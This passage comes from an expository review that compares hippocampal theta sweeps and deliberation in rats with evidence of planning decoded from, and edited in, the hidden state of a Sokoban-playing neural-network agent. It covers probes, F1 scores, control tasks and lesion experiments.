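They also examined recordings that Vollan and colleagues had made in an M-shaped maze. The rat had to visit the two side arms in turn, so it faced a choice on the way out, but on the way back it always had to turn into the central arm. Hippocampal activity alternated on both journeys. On the way back, the rat might have been thinking about the wrong arm. But activity also alternated at the outer corners, between cells for the arm ahead and cells for the corner itself, and there the track led only one way, so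 the rat had no second arm to consider. Entorhinal cells tuned to the matching direction consistently fired first, by about 35 milliseconds on the way out.

Nakano and colleagues then tested whether the sweeps cut through the empty corner of the maze. If they do, cells for the side arms should fire most just before the junction, because sweeps that start at the junction overshoot the arms. If the sweeps bend along the track, firing should peak at the junction. In the 21 cells they analysed, it peaked before the junction ($p < 0.05$). However, they compared the junction with whichever position had the highest average firing, which makes it easier to find a difference, and all the recordings came from one rat.

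Scanning is a weaker explanation for what happens when a rat pauses. Vollan and colleagues counted sweeps only while the rats ran faster than 15 centimetres per second, and the alternation weakened as the rats slowed. Johnson and Redish recorded sweeps during pauses, and those sweeps changed with practice, which a fixed scan would not explain.

A fixed scan doesn't rule out planning, because another brain region could evaluate whatever places the sweeps cross. But the sweeps' alternation alone is no longer good evidence that a rat is considering two arms.

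### Likely paths and learned maps

A rat doesn't know exactly where it will be in half a second. Ujfalussy and Orbán (2022), in *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences*, propose that each theta cycle represents one path, drawn at random from those the rat is likely to take. They reanalysed Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings from four rats and found that the represented paths varied more from cycle to cycle than they would if the hippocampus represented only the most likely one. They also found no sign that it represented the whole range of possible positions at once.

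Successive paths tended to deviate in opposite directions, which makes sampling more efficient because each path adds something the last one left out. But regular left-right scanning would produce the same tendency, so this finding doesn't favour either account.

The two accounts predict different sweeps when a rat strongly prefers one arm. If it takes the left arm on nine runs out of ten, about 90 percent of sampled paths should lead left, whereas a fixed scan would point left half the time. On a straight track, sampled paths should stay on the track because the rat never leaves it. The sweeps over the edge contradict this, unless the brain's model of the rat's movement ignores edges.

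A successor representation stores a summary of which places tend to follow which. It could also produce sweeps if the places that usually come next became active in order. These sweeps should develop with experience and lead only to places the rat has visited. If an experimenter closed a familiar corridor, the sweeps should continue into it until the rat had learned that it was closed. Sweeps into places the rat has never visited are hard to explain this way.

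Marshall, Ji and Burgess (2025) propose that the sweeps come before the learned connections between place cells and help the hippocampus form them. This would explain why sweeps occur in new surroundings. It also suggests that a rat without sweeps would learn a new maze more slowly but could still choose normally in a familiar one.

### Sweeps toward food and remembered places

Three studies from 2026 show that sweeps are more flexible than earlier recordings suggested. In *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit*, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues (2026) recorded from rats chasing moving targets. Mesa (2026) describes the target as a piece of food on a string in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*. During the chase, the sweeps narrowed toward the food even when the rat couldn't reach it. When the rat lost track of the food, the sweeps turned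 toward it before the rat did.

When the rat was standing still, the sweeps also turned before it did, and they reversed when it walked backward. None of this required the rat to have learned where a goal was. An earlier version of the study, *Attention-like regulation of theta sweeps in the brain's spatial navigation circuit*, adds that ordinary head-direction signals stayed aligned with the head, so the turning sweeps did not reflect a general change in the brain's sense of direction. Similar changes occurred in REM sleep.

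A visible piece of food may attract a rat's attention without any memory or plan. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, used recordings from rats that had to remember an unmarked goal in the Honeycomb maze, which the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre describes as 61 platforms that can each rise separately. A rat waited on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring platforms rose, then stepped onto one of them and waited again. It could rarely head straight for the goal, and it often turned around while waiting, so the researchers could distinguish the direction of the goal from the directions in which the rat faced and moved.

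The 137,651 sweeps from five rats aligned best with the goal, less well with the rat's movement and only weakly with its head. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps tended to run behind it. When the experimenters moved the goal, the sweeps aligned better with the new location than with the old one.

The sweeps also pointed more consistently toward the goal before correct choices than before mistakes. This comparison used the last five seconds of each wait and corrected for the rat's distance from the goal, since rats made more mistakes when they were farther away. The evidence is modest, with five rats and one-sided P values of $0.031$ and $0.014$ for two ways of correcting for distance.

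Yu and colleagues also analysed Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings, in which rats alternated between searching for food and returning home. They measured alignment by the cosine of the angle between sweep and goal, which is 1 for a sweep straight at the goal and averages 0 for random directions. The cosine averaged about 0.07 while the rats were searching and 0.16 on trips home. This bias toward the goal is real, but many of the sweeps could still be of other kinds. An average of 0.16 could arise, for example, if 16 percent of sweeps pointed straight home and the rest pointed in random directions.

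The third study, *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*, found both left-right and goal-directed sweeps in the same rats. Mesa reports that the rats either searched at random for water or learned three locations that changed each session. Left-right sweeps occurred in both conditions, but in the memory task they alternated with sweeps toward the goals. The goal-directed sweeps developed with learning, predicted the rat's upcoming path and were coordinated with activity in the prefrontal cortex.

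One circuit might produce both kinds of sweep. When Yu and colleagues added an input for the goal's direction to a model based on adaptation, the sweeps turned toward the goal. Without that input, the sweeps alternated between left and right.

### Planning, attention or both

The 2026 results rule out a scan that never varies. They do not show that the rats compared options. In the Honeycomb maze, the sweeps before a choice occurred while the rat still didn't know which two platforms would rise, so they could not have been a comparison of those platforms. A rat could choose well just by remembering the direction $g$ of the goal and stepping onto the platform whose direction $\phi_i$ is closest to it:

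$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i \cos(\phi_i - g)$$

If the goal is due north, a platform 60 degrees to the east scores 0.5 and one 120 degrees to the west scores −0.5, so the rat steps east. It doesn't need to imagine what happens after that step. A rat that remembered the goal's direction less well would make more mistakes and would probably have less accurate sweeps, which is the relation Yu and colleagues found. A remembered direction is therefore enough to explain this result, though they consider the sweeps a basis for planning.

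Attention, meaning favouring one location over others, fits all three studies. It also explains why sweeps follow a visible target that the rat has never had to remember. Edvard Moser told Mesa that he is tempted to call the effect attention, but that attention also requires the animal to ignore something else. A chase with two moving targets would test whether this requirement is met.

Attention could be part of planning, because a planner has to select places to evaluate. The best evidence that these sweeps contribute to planning comes from the task with three water locations, where the sweeps predicted the rat's path. Even there, the rat may have chosen its destination before attending to it.

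Nakano and colleagues propose an F-shaped maze, in which both side arms branch to the right of the stem. A fixed scan would send every second sweep into the empty space on the left. If the sweeps instead alternated between the two arms, they would depend on the rat's options.

A modified version could help separate planning from attention. Both arms would lead to the same food, and before each run the rat would see a barrier in one of them, around a bend and out of sight from the stem. It would have to be close to the stem because most sweeps are only about 25 centimetres long. At the start of the run, a light would flash at the entrance to a randomly chosen arm. If the sweeps follow whatever catches the rat's attention, they should favour the arm with the light. If they point toward the goal regardless of the route, moving the barrier should make no difference. If the rat is planning, the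 sweeps should represent both arms at first and then favour the open one, including on the first run after the barrier moves.

A rat that had already chosen the open arm might also attend to it, so the experimenter would still need to check whether reward-related neurons in the ventral striatum fire less after a sweep toward the barrier.

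## Reading future moves from a network's activity

Researchers can record only a small sample of a rat's neurons, but in the DRC agent, the network that plays Sokoban, they can record every number in the hidden state at every update. It is harder to decide what it means when they can read a future move from those numbers.

### Labels taken from the future

To train a probe, researchers need examples of the network's activity paired with correct answers. Bush and colleagues let the agent play 3,000 levels to the end. They then labeled every square at every move with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left or right), or "never" if no such push followed.

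Suppose a box stands two squares to the left of a target and the agent will push it right twice. The box's square and the square in between get the label "right". The target gets "never", because the box will stay there. After the first push, the square the box has just left also changes to "never". Bush and colleagues similarly labeled each square with the direction in which the agent would next step onto it.

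Each layer of the agent holds 32 numbers per square in its cell state, the part of the hidden state that serves as memory. With $g$ for these numbers, a linear probe computes a total for each label $k$,

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and predicts the label with the highest total. Training adjusts only the weights $w_k$. Five labels with 32 weights each make 160 weights, which the probe uses at every square alike. Such a probe cannot combine information from different squares, so the network must already have brought together whatever the prediction requires.

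### Why accuracy misleads

For most squares, the correct answer is "never", because the agent won't push a box off them again. A useless probe can therefore look accurate. If the agent's only remaining pushes on a 64-square board are to the right off four squares, a probe that answers "never" everywhere is correct on 60 squares, or 94 percent. Another probe predicts pushes to the right off five squares and is correct about three of them. It makes two false predictions and misses one square, so it is correct on 61 squares, or 95 percent.

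The F1 score separates these probes much better. Precision $P$ is the share of a probe's predictions of a label that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of actual cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The probe that marks five squares has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75 for "right", which gives an F1 of 0.67. The probe that always answers "never" has an F1 of 0 for "right". Bush and colleagues use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all five labels, so each direction counts as much as "never".

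### What the probes predict

For box pushes, probes on the agent's second layer reached a macro F1 of 0.93, and probes on the other two layers reached 0.87. The same kind of probe reached only 0.25 when given the raw board instead of the network's activity. That probe labelled almost every square "never", and 93 percent of those labels were correct. The character's movements were somewhat harder to predict, with scores of 0.80 to 0.86 from the network's activity and 0.23 from the raw board.

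The decoded directions usually form connected routes from particular boxes to particular targets, which is why Bush and colleagues call them a plan. They are not a numbered list of actions, because they give the order of pushes within each route but not which box the agent will push first. Probes that received a whole layer and had to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than a baseline that received the raw board, despite having 64 times as many weights.

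Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on all three layers at once and used harder levels, where pushing the nearest box first often fails. Their probe for box directions reached an F1 of 86.4 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for the character's directions. It also predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. That figure counts only moves that happened, so a probe could do well on it while also predicting many pushes that never occurred. Such false predictions do lower the F1 score, but the two groups calculated F1 differently and on different levels, so their scores are not directly comparable.

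### A future that follows from the present

A probe can predict distant moves even if the network never looks ahead. In Sokoban, the present state and the chosen move completely determine the next state. If the agent also follows a fixed policy, always making the same move in the same state, then

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

where $s_t$ is the board together with the agent's hidden state, $\pi$ is the policy and $T$ stands for the rules of the game and the network's updates. Applying this rule repeatedly gives every later state, so every label follows from $s_t$.

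An agent could push a box along a straight corridor to a target five squares to the right by following the rule "if there is a box in front of you, push it", which selects one push at a time. The box's starting square and the four squares between it and the target would all have the label "right". A powerful probe with access to the board could learn that squares between a box and a target in a corridor usually have this label. It would then predict the last push four moves in advance, even though the agent represented no push beyond the next one.

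The same thing could happen with a rat that always turns left out of habit. A decoder trained to predict the rat's position five seconds later from place cells active on the stem would always predict the left arm correctly, even though the cells represented only the stem. Ordinary position decoding avoids this mistake because its firing-rate maps are based on the rat's position at the time of firing. The Sokoban probes are trained on what happens later, so their success needs more checking.

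### Limiting what the probe can do

Writing about language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if a network's activity preserves all of its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Using a weak probe partly solves this problem. The probes of Bush and colleagues, with 160 weights and access to a single square, cannot trace a corridor by themselves. But the network might still mark each square that has a box to its left, for some purpose other than planning, and the probe could use that mark.

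The raw-board baseline tests whether the answer was already easy to read from the input. For a single square, however, the comparison is uneven, because the baseline probe receives only the contents of that square, such as a wall or a box, while the network's activity there can reflect the whole board. When Bush and colleagues gave both probes a patch of nine squares, the baseline's macro F1 for box pushes rose from 0.25 to 0.52, while the score for the probe on the network's second layer rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. This is good evidence that the network stores the information square by square. But even a larger linear baseline can only add up separate contributions from the squares, so it cannot easily learn that a wall in one place makes a box somewhere else irrelevant.

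An untrained network makes a fairer baseline, because its random connections also mix information from neighbouring squares. Probes on an untrained network can score nearly as high as probes on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from the activity of ELMo, a language model. The probes were 97.2 percent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.3 percent accurate on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. In Sokoban, an experimenter could run the trained agent's games through a DRC network with random weights and probe it for the agent's pushes. A score close to 0.93 would mean that training had added little to what the probe could decode.

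Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one each time the word appeared. Since these labels had nothing to do with grammar, a probe could learn them only by memorizing words. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
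|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe is not meaningfully better at the real task, and it learns random labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is a poor guide to what ELMo represents. Selectivity also needs careful interpretation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, because the representation may make them easier to learn.

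A good control also has to preserve the shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, since experiments succeeded more often with earlier states. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they were not relying on position alone. In Sokoban, the equivalent control would shuffle labels among boards but keep each label on its own square, because boxes may rarely leave some squares, such as those along the edge.

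None of these controls fully resolves the fixed-policy objection. Random labels test whether a probe can memorize, but the agent's future pushes follow real regularities that a probe could learn without memorizing. A more informative test would use a second agent that plays equally well but often takes different routes. Experimenters could run both agents' games through the first agent's network and probe its activity for each agent's future pushes. If the network only preserved information about the board, the probes should predict both agents' pushes about equally well. If they predicted the first agent's distant pushes much better, the network's activity would contain information specific to that agent's future moves.

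### A plan that grows while the board stands still

The strongest reply to the objection is that the decoded plan became more accurate while the agent stood still. Bush and colleagues held the agent in place for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 internal updates, and applied the probe after each update. The macro F1 rose over these updates in all three layers. The board did not change, so a probe that worked out the future from a stored copy of the board would have had all the information it needed from the beginning. The improvement suggests that the network's updates computed something about the future that the probe could not compute itself.

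Some of the rise may come from how the researchers trained their probes. They used activity from ordinary play, recorded after the third update of each move. At the first updates, the network's information may not yet be in the form the probes were trained to decode. Training a separate probe for each update would show how much of the rise remains.

A single accurate read-out cannot show this growth. Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a ResNet and predicted its box directions with an F1 of 84.5 percent on medium levels, close to the DRC agent's 86.4 percent on hard levels. But the ResNet carries nothing over from one step to the next, so its decoded plan did not improve across steps. The plan develops from layer to layer within a move. Future moves can therefore be read from both networks, but only the DRC agent could use a pause to improve them.

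The order in which a plan grows can be even more informative. Bush and colleagues built levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor and another target at its entrance. The character starts beside a second box that it can push straight onto the entrance target, but doing so permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14.

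In five examples with the longest corridor, the decoded route at first led the character to make the fatal push. Over the next few steps, a route grew backward from the far end of the corridor. Once it reached the entrance, the planned first move changed, and the character pushed the box aside. This is close to what one would expect if a distant consequence had altered the choice. But the examples are few, and the researchers picked them from levels they had designed, so the timing alone does not prove that the growing route caused the change. To test that, experimenters have to alter the route, which they can do with the probe's weights.

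The F1 score measures agreement with what the agent later does, so a rising score does not mean that the plan is getting better at solving the puzzle. An agent that planned a disastrous push and carried it out would score perfectly. Agreement should also rise before almost any decision. In the drift-diffusion model, for example, the running total predicts the final choice increasingly well as it approaches a limit, but it does not represent any future state. The corridor examples are stronger evidence of planning because the route extends to places that the character will reach only much later.

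### Plans before and during pacing

If the agent paces in cycles to gain time to plan, its plan should be poor when a cycle starts. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on hard levels by pairing each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another game, outside any cycle. The F1 for box directions was 51 percent at the start of cycles and 68 percent at the matched steps. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points elsewhere. The decoded plans also lengthened faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37.

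The difference at the start is more informative than the faster rise, which may not reflect anything special about cycles, because a less complete plan has more room to improve. Suppose every step removed the same fraction of the remaining shortfall from 100 percent. Outside cycles, the shortfall is about 32 points, and a gain of 0.60 points removes 1.9 percent of it. At the start of cycles, the shortfall is 49 points, and the same fraction of it is 0.92 points, almost exactly the observed gain. The network may therefore compute in the same way whether or not it is circling, and circle when its plan is still poor.

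The lower starting score could also arise because the agent circles on levels where its later behaviour is harder to predict, whatever the state of its plan. Comparing the probe's score at the start of a cycle with its score on the same level several moves later would help distinguish a plan that is still forming from one that never becomes readable.

### Emergence during training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes for each copy, since an agent that plays differently makes different future pushes. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy solved when given five extra steps to think. Copies whose plans were easier to read gained more from the extra time, and the gain became reliable only once the plans were fairly well formed. Over the same period,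 the agent became able to improve its decoded plan during thinking steps.

One would expect this if the agent used the plans to benefit from a pause. But many things improve early in training, and any two of them will tend to be correlated. The agent's moves are also erratic early in training, so they are hard to predict however its network works. As play becomes more consistent, the probe's score should rise even if the agent does not get better at looking ahead. A stronger test would compare agents that play equally well without extra time but have plans of different quality. If the agents with more readable plans still gained more from thinking steps, general skill could not explain the relation.

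### Looking for a comparison between routes

Decoded routes sometimes change in ways that suggest the agent is evaluating them. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a route mid-game, the agent's decoded plan switched to a detour over the following steps. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not in others. The agent may therefore replace a blocked route without always looking for a better one when its current route still works.

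Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a more direct sign, a separate value for each possible route. A probe on a whole layer accounted for at least 97.7 percent of the variation in the agent's estimate of its future reward. Probes on single squares accounted for 41 to 79 percent, and the researchers found no pattern in them that matched the values of different plans. They suspect that the whole-layer probe indirectly counts the squares the character will step on, and that number nearly determines the reward. The agent might still compare routes in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, or it might improve a single route without searching.

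## Disturbing the rat brain during choice

Place cells represent the arms of a maze while a rat hesitates, but the rat might hesitate and choose in the same way without this activity. To test this, researchers have damaged or silenced parts of the brain and observed the effects on VTE and choice. In more recent experiments, a computer detects a ripple or a particular phase of theta and disrupts the activity within milliseconds.

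### Rats without most of the hippocampus

Bett and colleagues trained rats in a maze that forked twice, laid out like the maze with ends A to D. In each block of trials, food stayed in one of the four goal boxes. The rat searched until it found the food, then had nine more trials before the food moved to another box. After this training, six rats received injections of ibotenic acid, which destroyed on average 82 percent of the cells in the dorsal (upper) hippocampus and 38 percent in the ventral (lower) part. Five control rats had surgery without the acid. In the test sessions after surgery, the rats had to jump a 14-centimetre gap to reach a box, so a wrong choice wasted more effort.

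The lesioned rats made more errors than the controls, both while searching and after they had found the food. Yet they turned their heads between the alleys about as often per trial ($p = 0.88$). The timing seemed to differ between the groups, as control rats showed more VTE before they found the food than afterwards, whereas lesioned rats showed little in either phase. A difference in the search phase would hardly affect the overall average, because the nine trials after each discovery make up much of the data.

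This difference is uncertain because Bett and colleagues report no direct test of whether the change in the five controls (significant, $p < 0.05$) differed from the change in the six lesioned rats (non-significant, $p < 0.14$). Once the rats had found the food, VTE fell over later trials in both groups, so its decline with practice does not seem to require an intact hippocampus.

The same rats then learned to choose between a doorway with a black curtain and one with a white curtain, much as Tolman's rats had. Lesioned and control rats learned equally well, and both showed a lot of VTE in the first sessions and little by the eighth. The experimenters swapped the curtains several times a day, so a rat had to look to see which curtain was where. It could have turned its head for this purpose without remembering what lay behind the doors.

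A head turn is therefore not always evidence of hippocampal look-ahead. Some VTE must depend on other parts of the brain, or on the cells that survived the lesions. Bett and colleagues also point out that the rats learned the spatial task before surgery and the curtain task afterwards, in a different apparatus, so the need for spatial memory may not be the only reason the results differed between the tasks.

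When the experimenters added a third doorway with a grey curtain and no food behind it, VTE increased and accuracy fell in both lesioned and control rats. The rats may have needed to look more because they had more options. The doorway's newness may also have contributed, as may its grey curtain, since grey is harder to tell from black or white than black is from white.

The lesions damaged both the dorsal and ventral parts of the hippocampus, so they cannot show which part matters for VTE. Earlier studies reviewed by Bett and colleagues found that dorsal damage is enough to impair flexible spatial memory, while ventral damage often leaves spatial memory intact. Johnson and Redish also recorded the sweeps in the dorsal part. Surviving ventral tissue could still have helped the rats on the curtain task, but the two rats with the most ventral damage did slightly better on it than the other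 four.

An earlier experiment by Hu and Amsel found that hippocampal lesions impaired learning of a black-white choice and temporarily reduced VTE. They made the lesions with electric current, which may have damaged areas beyond the hippocampus. Drugs that act on the whole brain are even less specific. Drugs that block NMDA receptors, which many kinds of learning require, reduce VTE, but Bett and colleagues caution that this effect may not come from the hippocampus.

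### Prefrontal cortex and the path to the hippocampus

If the prefrontal cortex directs the hippocampus to represent possible futures, disrupting it should change both the rat's hesitation and its theta sequences. Schmidt, Duin and Redish (2019), in *Disrupting the medial prefrontal cortex alters hippocampal sequences during deliberative decision making*, tested this in rats on Restaurant Row, where a tone signals the wait at each feeder. They disrupted the medial prefrontal cortex using DREADDs, engineered receptors that let a drug change the activity of neurons carrying them. The rats then showed less VTE, and their hippocampal theta sequences were impaired.

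The impairment mainly affected the beginning of each sequence, which represents the rat's own position, rather than the later part, which represents positions ahead. This fits the idea that the prefrontal cortex helps to start the sequences. It fits less well with the idea that it supplies the destination, because then the far end should have been impaired most. The change in behaviour may also account for part of the change in the sequences, because they vary with running speed. A rat that pauses less will produce different sequences even if nothing else in its brain has changed.

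*The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* (Stout, Hallock and colleagues, 2022) reviews a similar experiment, in which researchers used light to disrupt the medial prefrontal cortex while rats alternated between two arms. Accuracy fell only when the disruption came during the choice, but VTE decreased regardless of when in the trial it came. Rats could therefore show less VTE and still choose well, although larger decreases in VTE tended to accompany poorer performance.

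Stout and colleagues found the opposite combination, normal amounts of VTE with poor choices. Nine trained rats had to choose the arm they had not chosen on the previous trial, after a delay of 30 seconds. The researchers used the drug muscimol to silence neurons in the nucleus reuniens, a small region of the thalamus that connects the medial prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. This did not significantly change the share of trials with VTE ($p = 0.64$), but it reduced accuracy on trials with and without VTE.

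Some rats then chose the same wrong arm repeatedly, even though they paused and looked both ways. One rat showed VTE on every trial under muscimol, and more than half of its trials were part of a run of repeated errors. Across the group, VTE became more common during repeated errors ($p = 0.008$). Theta activity in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus became less synchronized during VTE, but not significantly so on other trials.

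Stout and colleagues suggest that these rats tried to deliberate and failed because the two regions could not communicate properly. They acknowledge that the rats may instead have forgotten their last choice, in which case normal communication would not have helped much. The link to VTE is also fairly weak. About three-quarters of the repeated errors occurred without VTE, whether or not the rats had received the drug, and the drug's effects on repeated errors with and without VTE did not differ significantly when directly compared. But the experiment shows that a rat can pause and look both ways without choosing any better.

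*Flexible coding schemes in dorsomedial prefrontal cortex underlie decision-making during delay discounting* reports that inhibiting part of the prefrontal cortex with light made animals more impulsive when choosing between levers. At a delay where the animals had no clear preference, inhibition led to longer runs of low-value choices. The paper attributes this to a failure to deliberate, but animals that had become less willing to wait could behave the same way. Some hippocampal processing also does not depend on the medial prefrontal cortex. In *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex*, Park, O'Reilly Sparks and colleagues (2025) describe both this processing and cognitive control in rats without that region.

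### Interrupting ripples

Ripples accompany most replay, so if rats used replay to deliberate at the fork, interrupting ripples should reduce VTE or make it useless. In *Interplay between Hippocampal Sharp-Wave-Ripple Events and Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors*, Papale, Zielinski and colleagues (2016) first examined when ripples and VTE occur, recording from six rats on the task in which rats adjust the delay of the larger reward themselves. Ripples occurred while the rats waited at the feeders but not while they passed the choice point, even when they paused there.

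At the choice point, the decoded position mostly matched the rat's actual position. The small part of the decoding that reached the feeders was divided fairly evenly between them on laps with VTE and favoured the chosen side on other laps. Papale and colleagues note that this agrees with recordings by Amemiya and Redish, who studied how clonidine affects rats' decisions. Clonidine reduces the release of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in arousal. A drug like this can change attention, movement and hippocampal activity at once, so VTE and look-ahead could change together without either causing the change in the other.

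Ripples were slightly less frequent at the feeder both before and after a lap with VTE. The relation was detectable across more than 11,000 feeder visits ($p = 0.02$ in each direction), but it explained only about 0.01 percent of the variation in ripple rate, compared with about 20 percent for the change across sessions. The number of ripples a rat had just produced would therefore barely help predict whether it would pause on the next lap.

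The evidence from disruption is stronger. Papale and colleagues reanalysed an experiment published by Jadhav and colleagues in 2012, in which rats learned to alternate between the side arms of a W-shaped maze. Whenever a computer detected a ripple, it interrupted the ripple by stimulating a bundle of fibres that connects the two sides of the hippocampus. These rats made more errors when they had to remember which side arm they had visited last, but not when they only had to return to the centre.

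They also hesitated more. On 1,719 passes through the choice point, their head-movement scores were about 0.6 standard deviations higher than those on 1,461 passes by control rats. This difference appeared both during early learning and on later days, and the extra errors did not fully explain it. But the analysis treats each pass as a separate observation, and passes by the same rat tend to be alike, so the reported $p$-value, below $10^{-67}$, greatly overstates the certainty.

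This result makes it unlikely that ripples produce the pause. Papale and colleagues suggest that ripples help the rat build and maintain its map of the task, so a rat without them remains uncertain and deliberates more. But greater uncertainty would also make comparing cached values take longer. The extra VTE may mean that the rats were thinking harder, or only that they were slower to choose an arm.

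### Disrupting theta while sparing place cells

Testing whether the order of place-cell firing matters requires disrupting that order while the cells keep firing in their usual places. Experimenters can do this by manipulating the medial septum, a region that helps set the theta rhythm. Robinson, Wilmot and Hasselmo report in a review that place cells still represent location when experimenters inactivate the medial septum or drive its neurons, but that inactivation disrupts theta sequences.

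Infusing gabazine, a drug that blocks inhibition, into the septum abolishes theta but leaves place-cell activity intact. Rats given this drug had the same spatial memory deficit as rats whose septum had been silenced altogether, so place cells that fire in the right places are not enough for normal navigation. Milder changes to the rhythm may do less harm. In one optogenetic experiment, light pulses imposed frequencies from 4 to 20 Hz, but memory suffered only at 10 Hz or above.

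Joshi and colleagues developed a more precise method, described in their 2025 preprint *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*. They made certain neurons in the medial septum sensitive to light. While a rat ran, a computer tracked its theta rhythm and delivered light during the rising phase of each cycle, when place cells normally fire least. The resulting extra spikes reduced theta and disturbed the sequences. The light-sensitive protein and the optic fibre both reached the septum in six rats, but one or the other missed in four more, which could therefore serve as controls.

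The place cells' preferred locations stayed much the same with the light on or off. Joshi and colleagues also found no clear difference between the groups in the rate or length of ripples during rest ($p = 0.45$ and $p = 0.94$), and replay still followed paths through the maze. With so few rats, these comparisons could have missed moderate effects. Still, Joshi and colleagues could attribute the effects of their stimulation to theta more confidently than Liu and colleagues could in a 2023 experiment, where disrupting entorhinal input during running impaired both theta sequences and replay.

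The rats with disrupted theta learned to return to the central arm of a W-shaped maze, but over 300 trials they did not improve at alternating between the side arms. Control rats learned to alternate well in roughly 50 to 100 trials. The deficit continued through the middle third of each session, when the light was off. Joshi and colleagues suggest that losing the sequences during early experience interfered with rapid learning.

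A reviewer of the preprint pointed out that theta had not fully recovered during those periods, so the stimulation may still have been affecting the brain. The reviewer also suggested that the rats may have learned the rule but been unable to remember their last visit. The repeated errors under muscimol are hard to interpret for a similar reason.

A further limitation is that the light came on only while the rat was running, so it did not disturb brain activity during any pause at the fork. The deficit therefore shows that normal theta timing during running helps rats learn or perform the task, but not that a rat standing at a fork uses theta sequences to choose.

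### Replacing left with right

All of these experiments remove or scramble activity. If the rat then chooses badly, the activity was probably useful, but the experimenter does not know which part of its content mattered, if any. A lesion that removes look-ahead to the left arm also removes look-ahead to the right arm, along with much of the rat's memory for where it is and where it has been.

A more informative experiment would leave the amount of activity unchanged and alter only which arm it represents. While a rat hesitated at the fork, the experimenter would replace a sweep to the left with one to the right and see which way the rat turned. Its effect could be measured as

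$$E = P(\text{right} \mid \text{imposed right sweep}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{no imposed sweep})$$

A positive $E$ would be good evidence of causal use, but it would not establish planning, because the sweep might work as an instruction to turn right. To test this, the experimenter could impose the same sweep when the rat knows the right arm leads to food and when it knows the arm is empty. If the sweep is an instruction, $E$ should be positive in both cases. If the rat evaluates the place that the sweep represents, $E$ should be positive when there is food and negative when there is none. Jensen and colleagues found this reversal between their network's successful and unsuccessful rollouts. In rats, the test would work best soon after the food has moved, while they are still undecided enough for one sweep to change their choice.

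Computers can already respond to a ripple or a phase of theta quickly enough to alter it, but such an experiment would also need them to respond to the arm that a sweep represents, which is harder. At 8 Hz a theta cycle lasts 125 milliseconds, and if the sweep runs ahead of the rat for half of that time, about 60 milliseconds are available. If the decoder needs 20 milliseconds of spikes and the light takes another 10 milliseconds to affect the place cells, about 30 milliseconds would remain to change the sweep. Recording too few cells would also cause false alarms.

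Because sweeps often alternate sides, the experimenter could instead use one sweep to predict the side of the next and prepare to block it. This would still remove activity, but would select it by content. Blocking only left sweeps on some runs and only right sweeps on others would remove similar amounts of activity each time. If the rat's choices depended on which side the experimenter blocked, general damage to memory or attention could not easily explain the difference.

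Adding the missing content is the hardest part. Researchers have given a sleeping mouse rewarding brain stimulation when a particular place cell fired, and the mouse, once awake, went to the place that the cell represents. This shows that activity representing a place can acquire value and guide later behaviour, but through learning rather than by changing a choice in progress. Researchers have also used light to activate selected place cells in mice running through a virtual maze, which influenced where the mice behaved as if they expected a reward. This comes closer to writing a location into the hippocampus, but it does not reproduce an ordered path within a single theta cycle. The optical equipment also holds the mouse's head still, so the mouse cannot turn it from one arm to the other.

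## Changing the plan inside a network

An experimenter can edit the DRC agent's plan with a few lines of code, because any number in its hidden state can be overwritten between updates. The weights of a probe that reads the plan indicate which numbers to change. Nobody can yet make the equivalent edit in a hesitating rat by swapping a sweep to the left for a sweep to the right.

### How an edit works

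With $h$ for the numbers at a square and $p$ for a probe's weights, the probe's score for a label such as "right" is $h \cdot p$. To make the probe read "right" at a square, the experimenter raises this score to a chosen level $\alpha$ and changes $h$ as little as possible:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{|p|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

If the score is already at least $\alpha$, the edit does nothing. For example, if $h = (1, 0)$, $p = (3, 4)$ and $\alpha = 13$, the score is 3, which is 10 too low. Since $|p|^2 = 25$, the edit adds $10/25$ of $p$, or $(1.2, 1.6)$, and the new state is $(2.2, 1.6)$. Its score is $3 \times 2.2 + 4 \times 1.6 = 13$.

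Taufeeque and colleagues used this formula and also set the scores of the competing labels to 0. Bush and colleagues instead added $p$, which in the example would give $(4, 4)$, with a score of 28. Adding $p$ raises the score by the same amount whatever its starting value, so it can overshoot.

### Sending the agent the long way round

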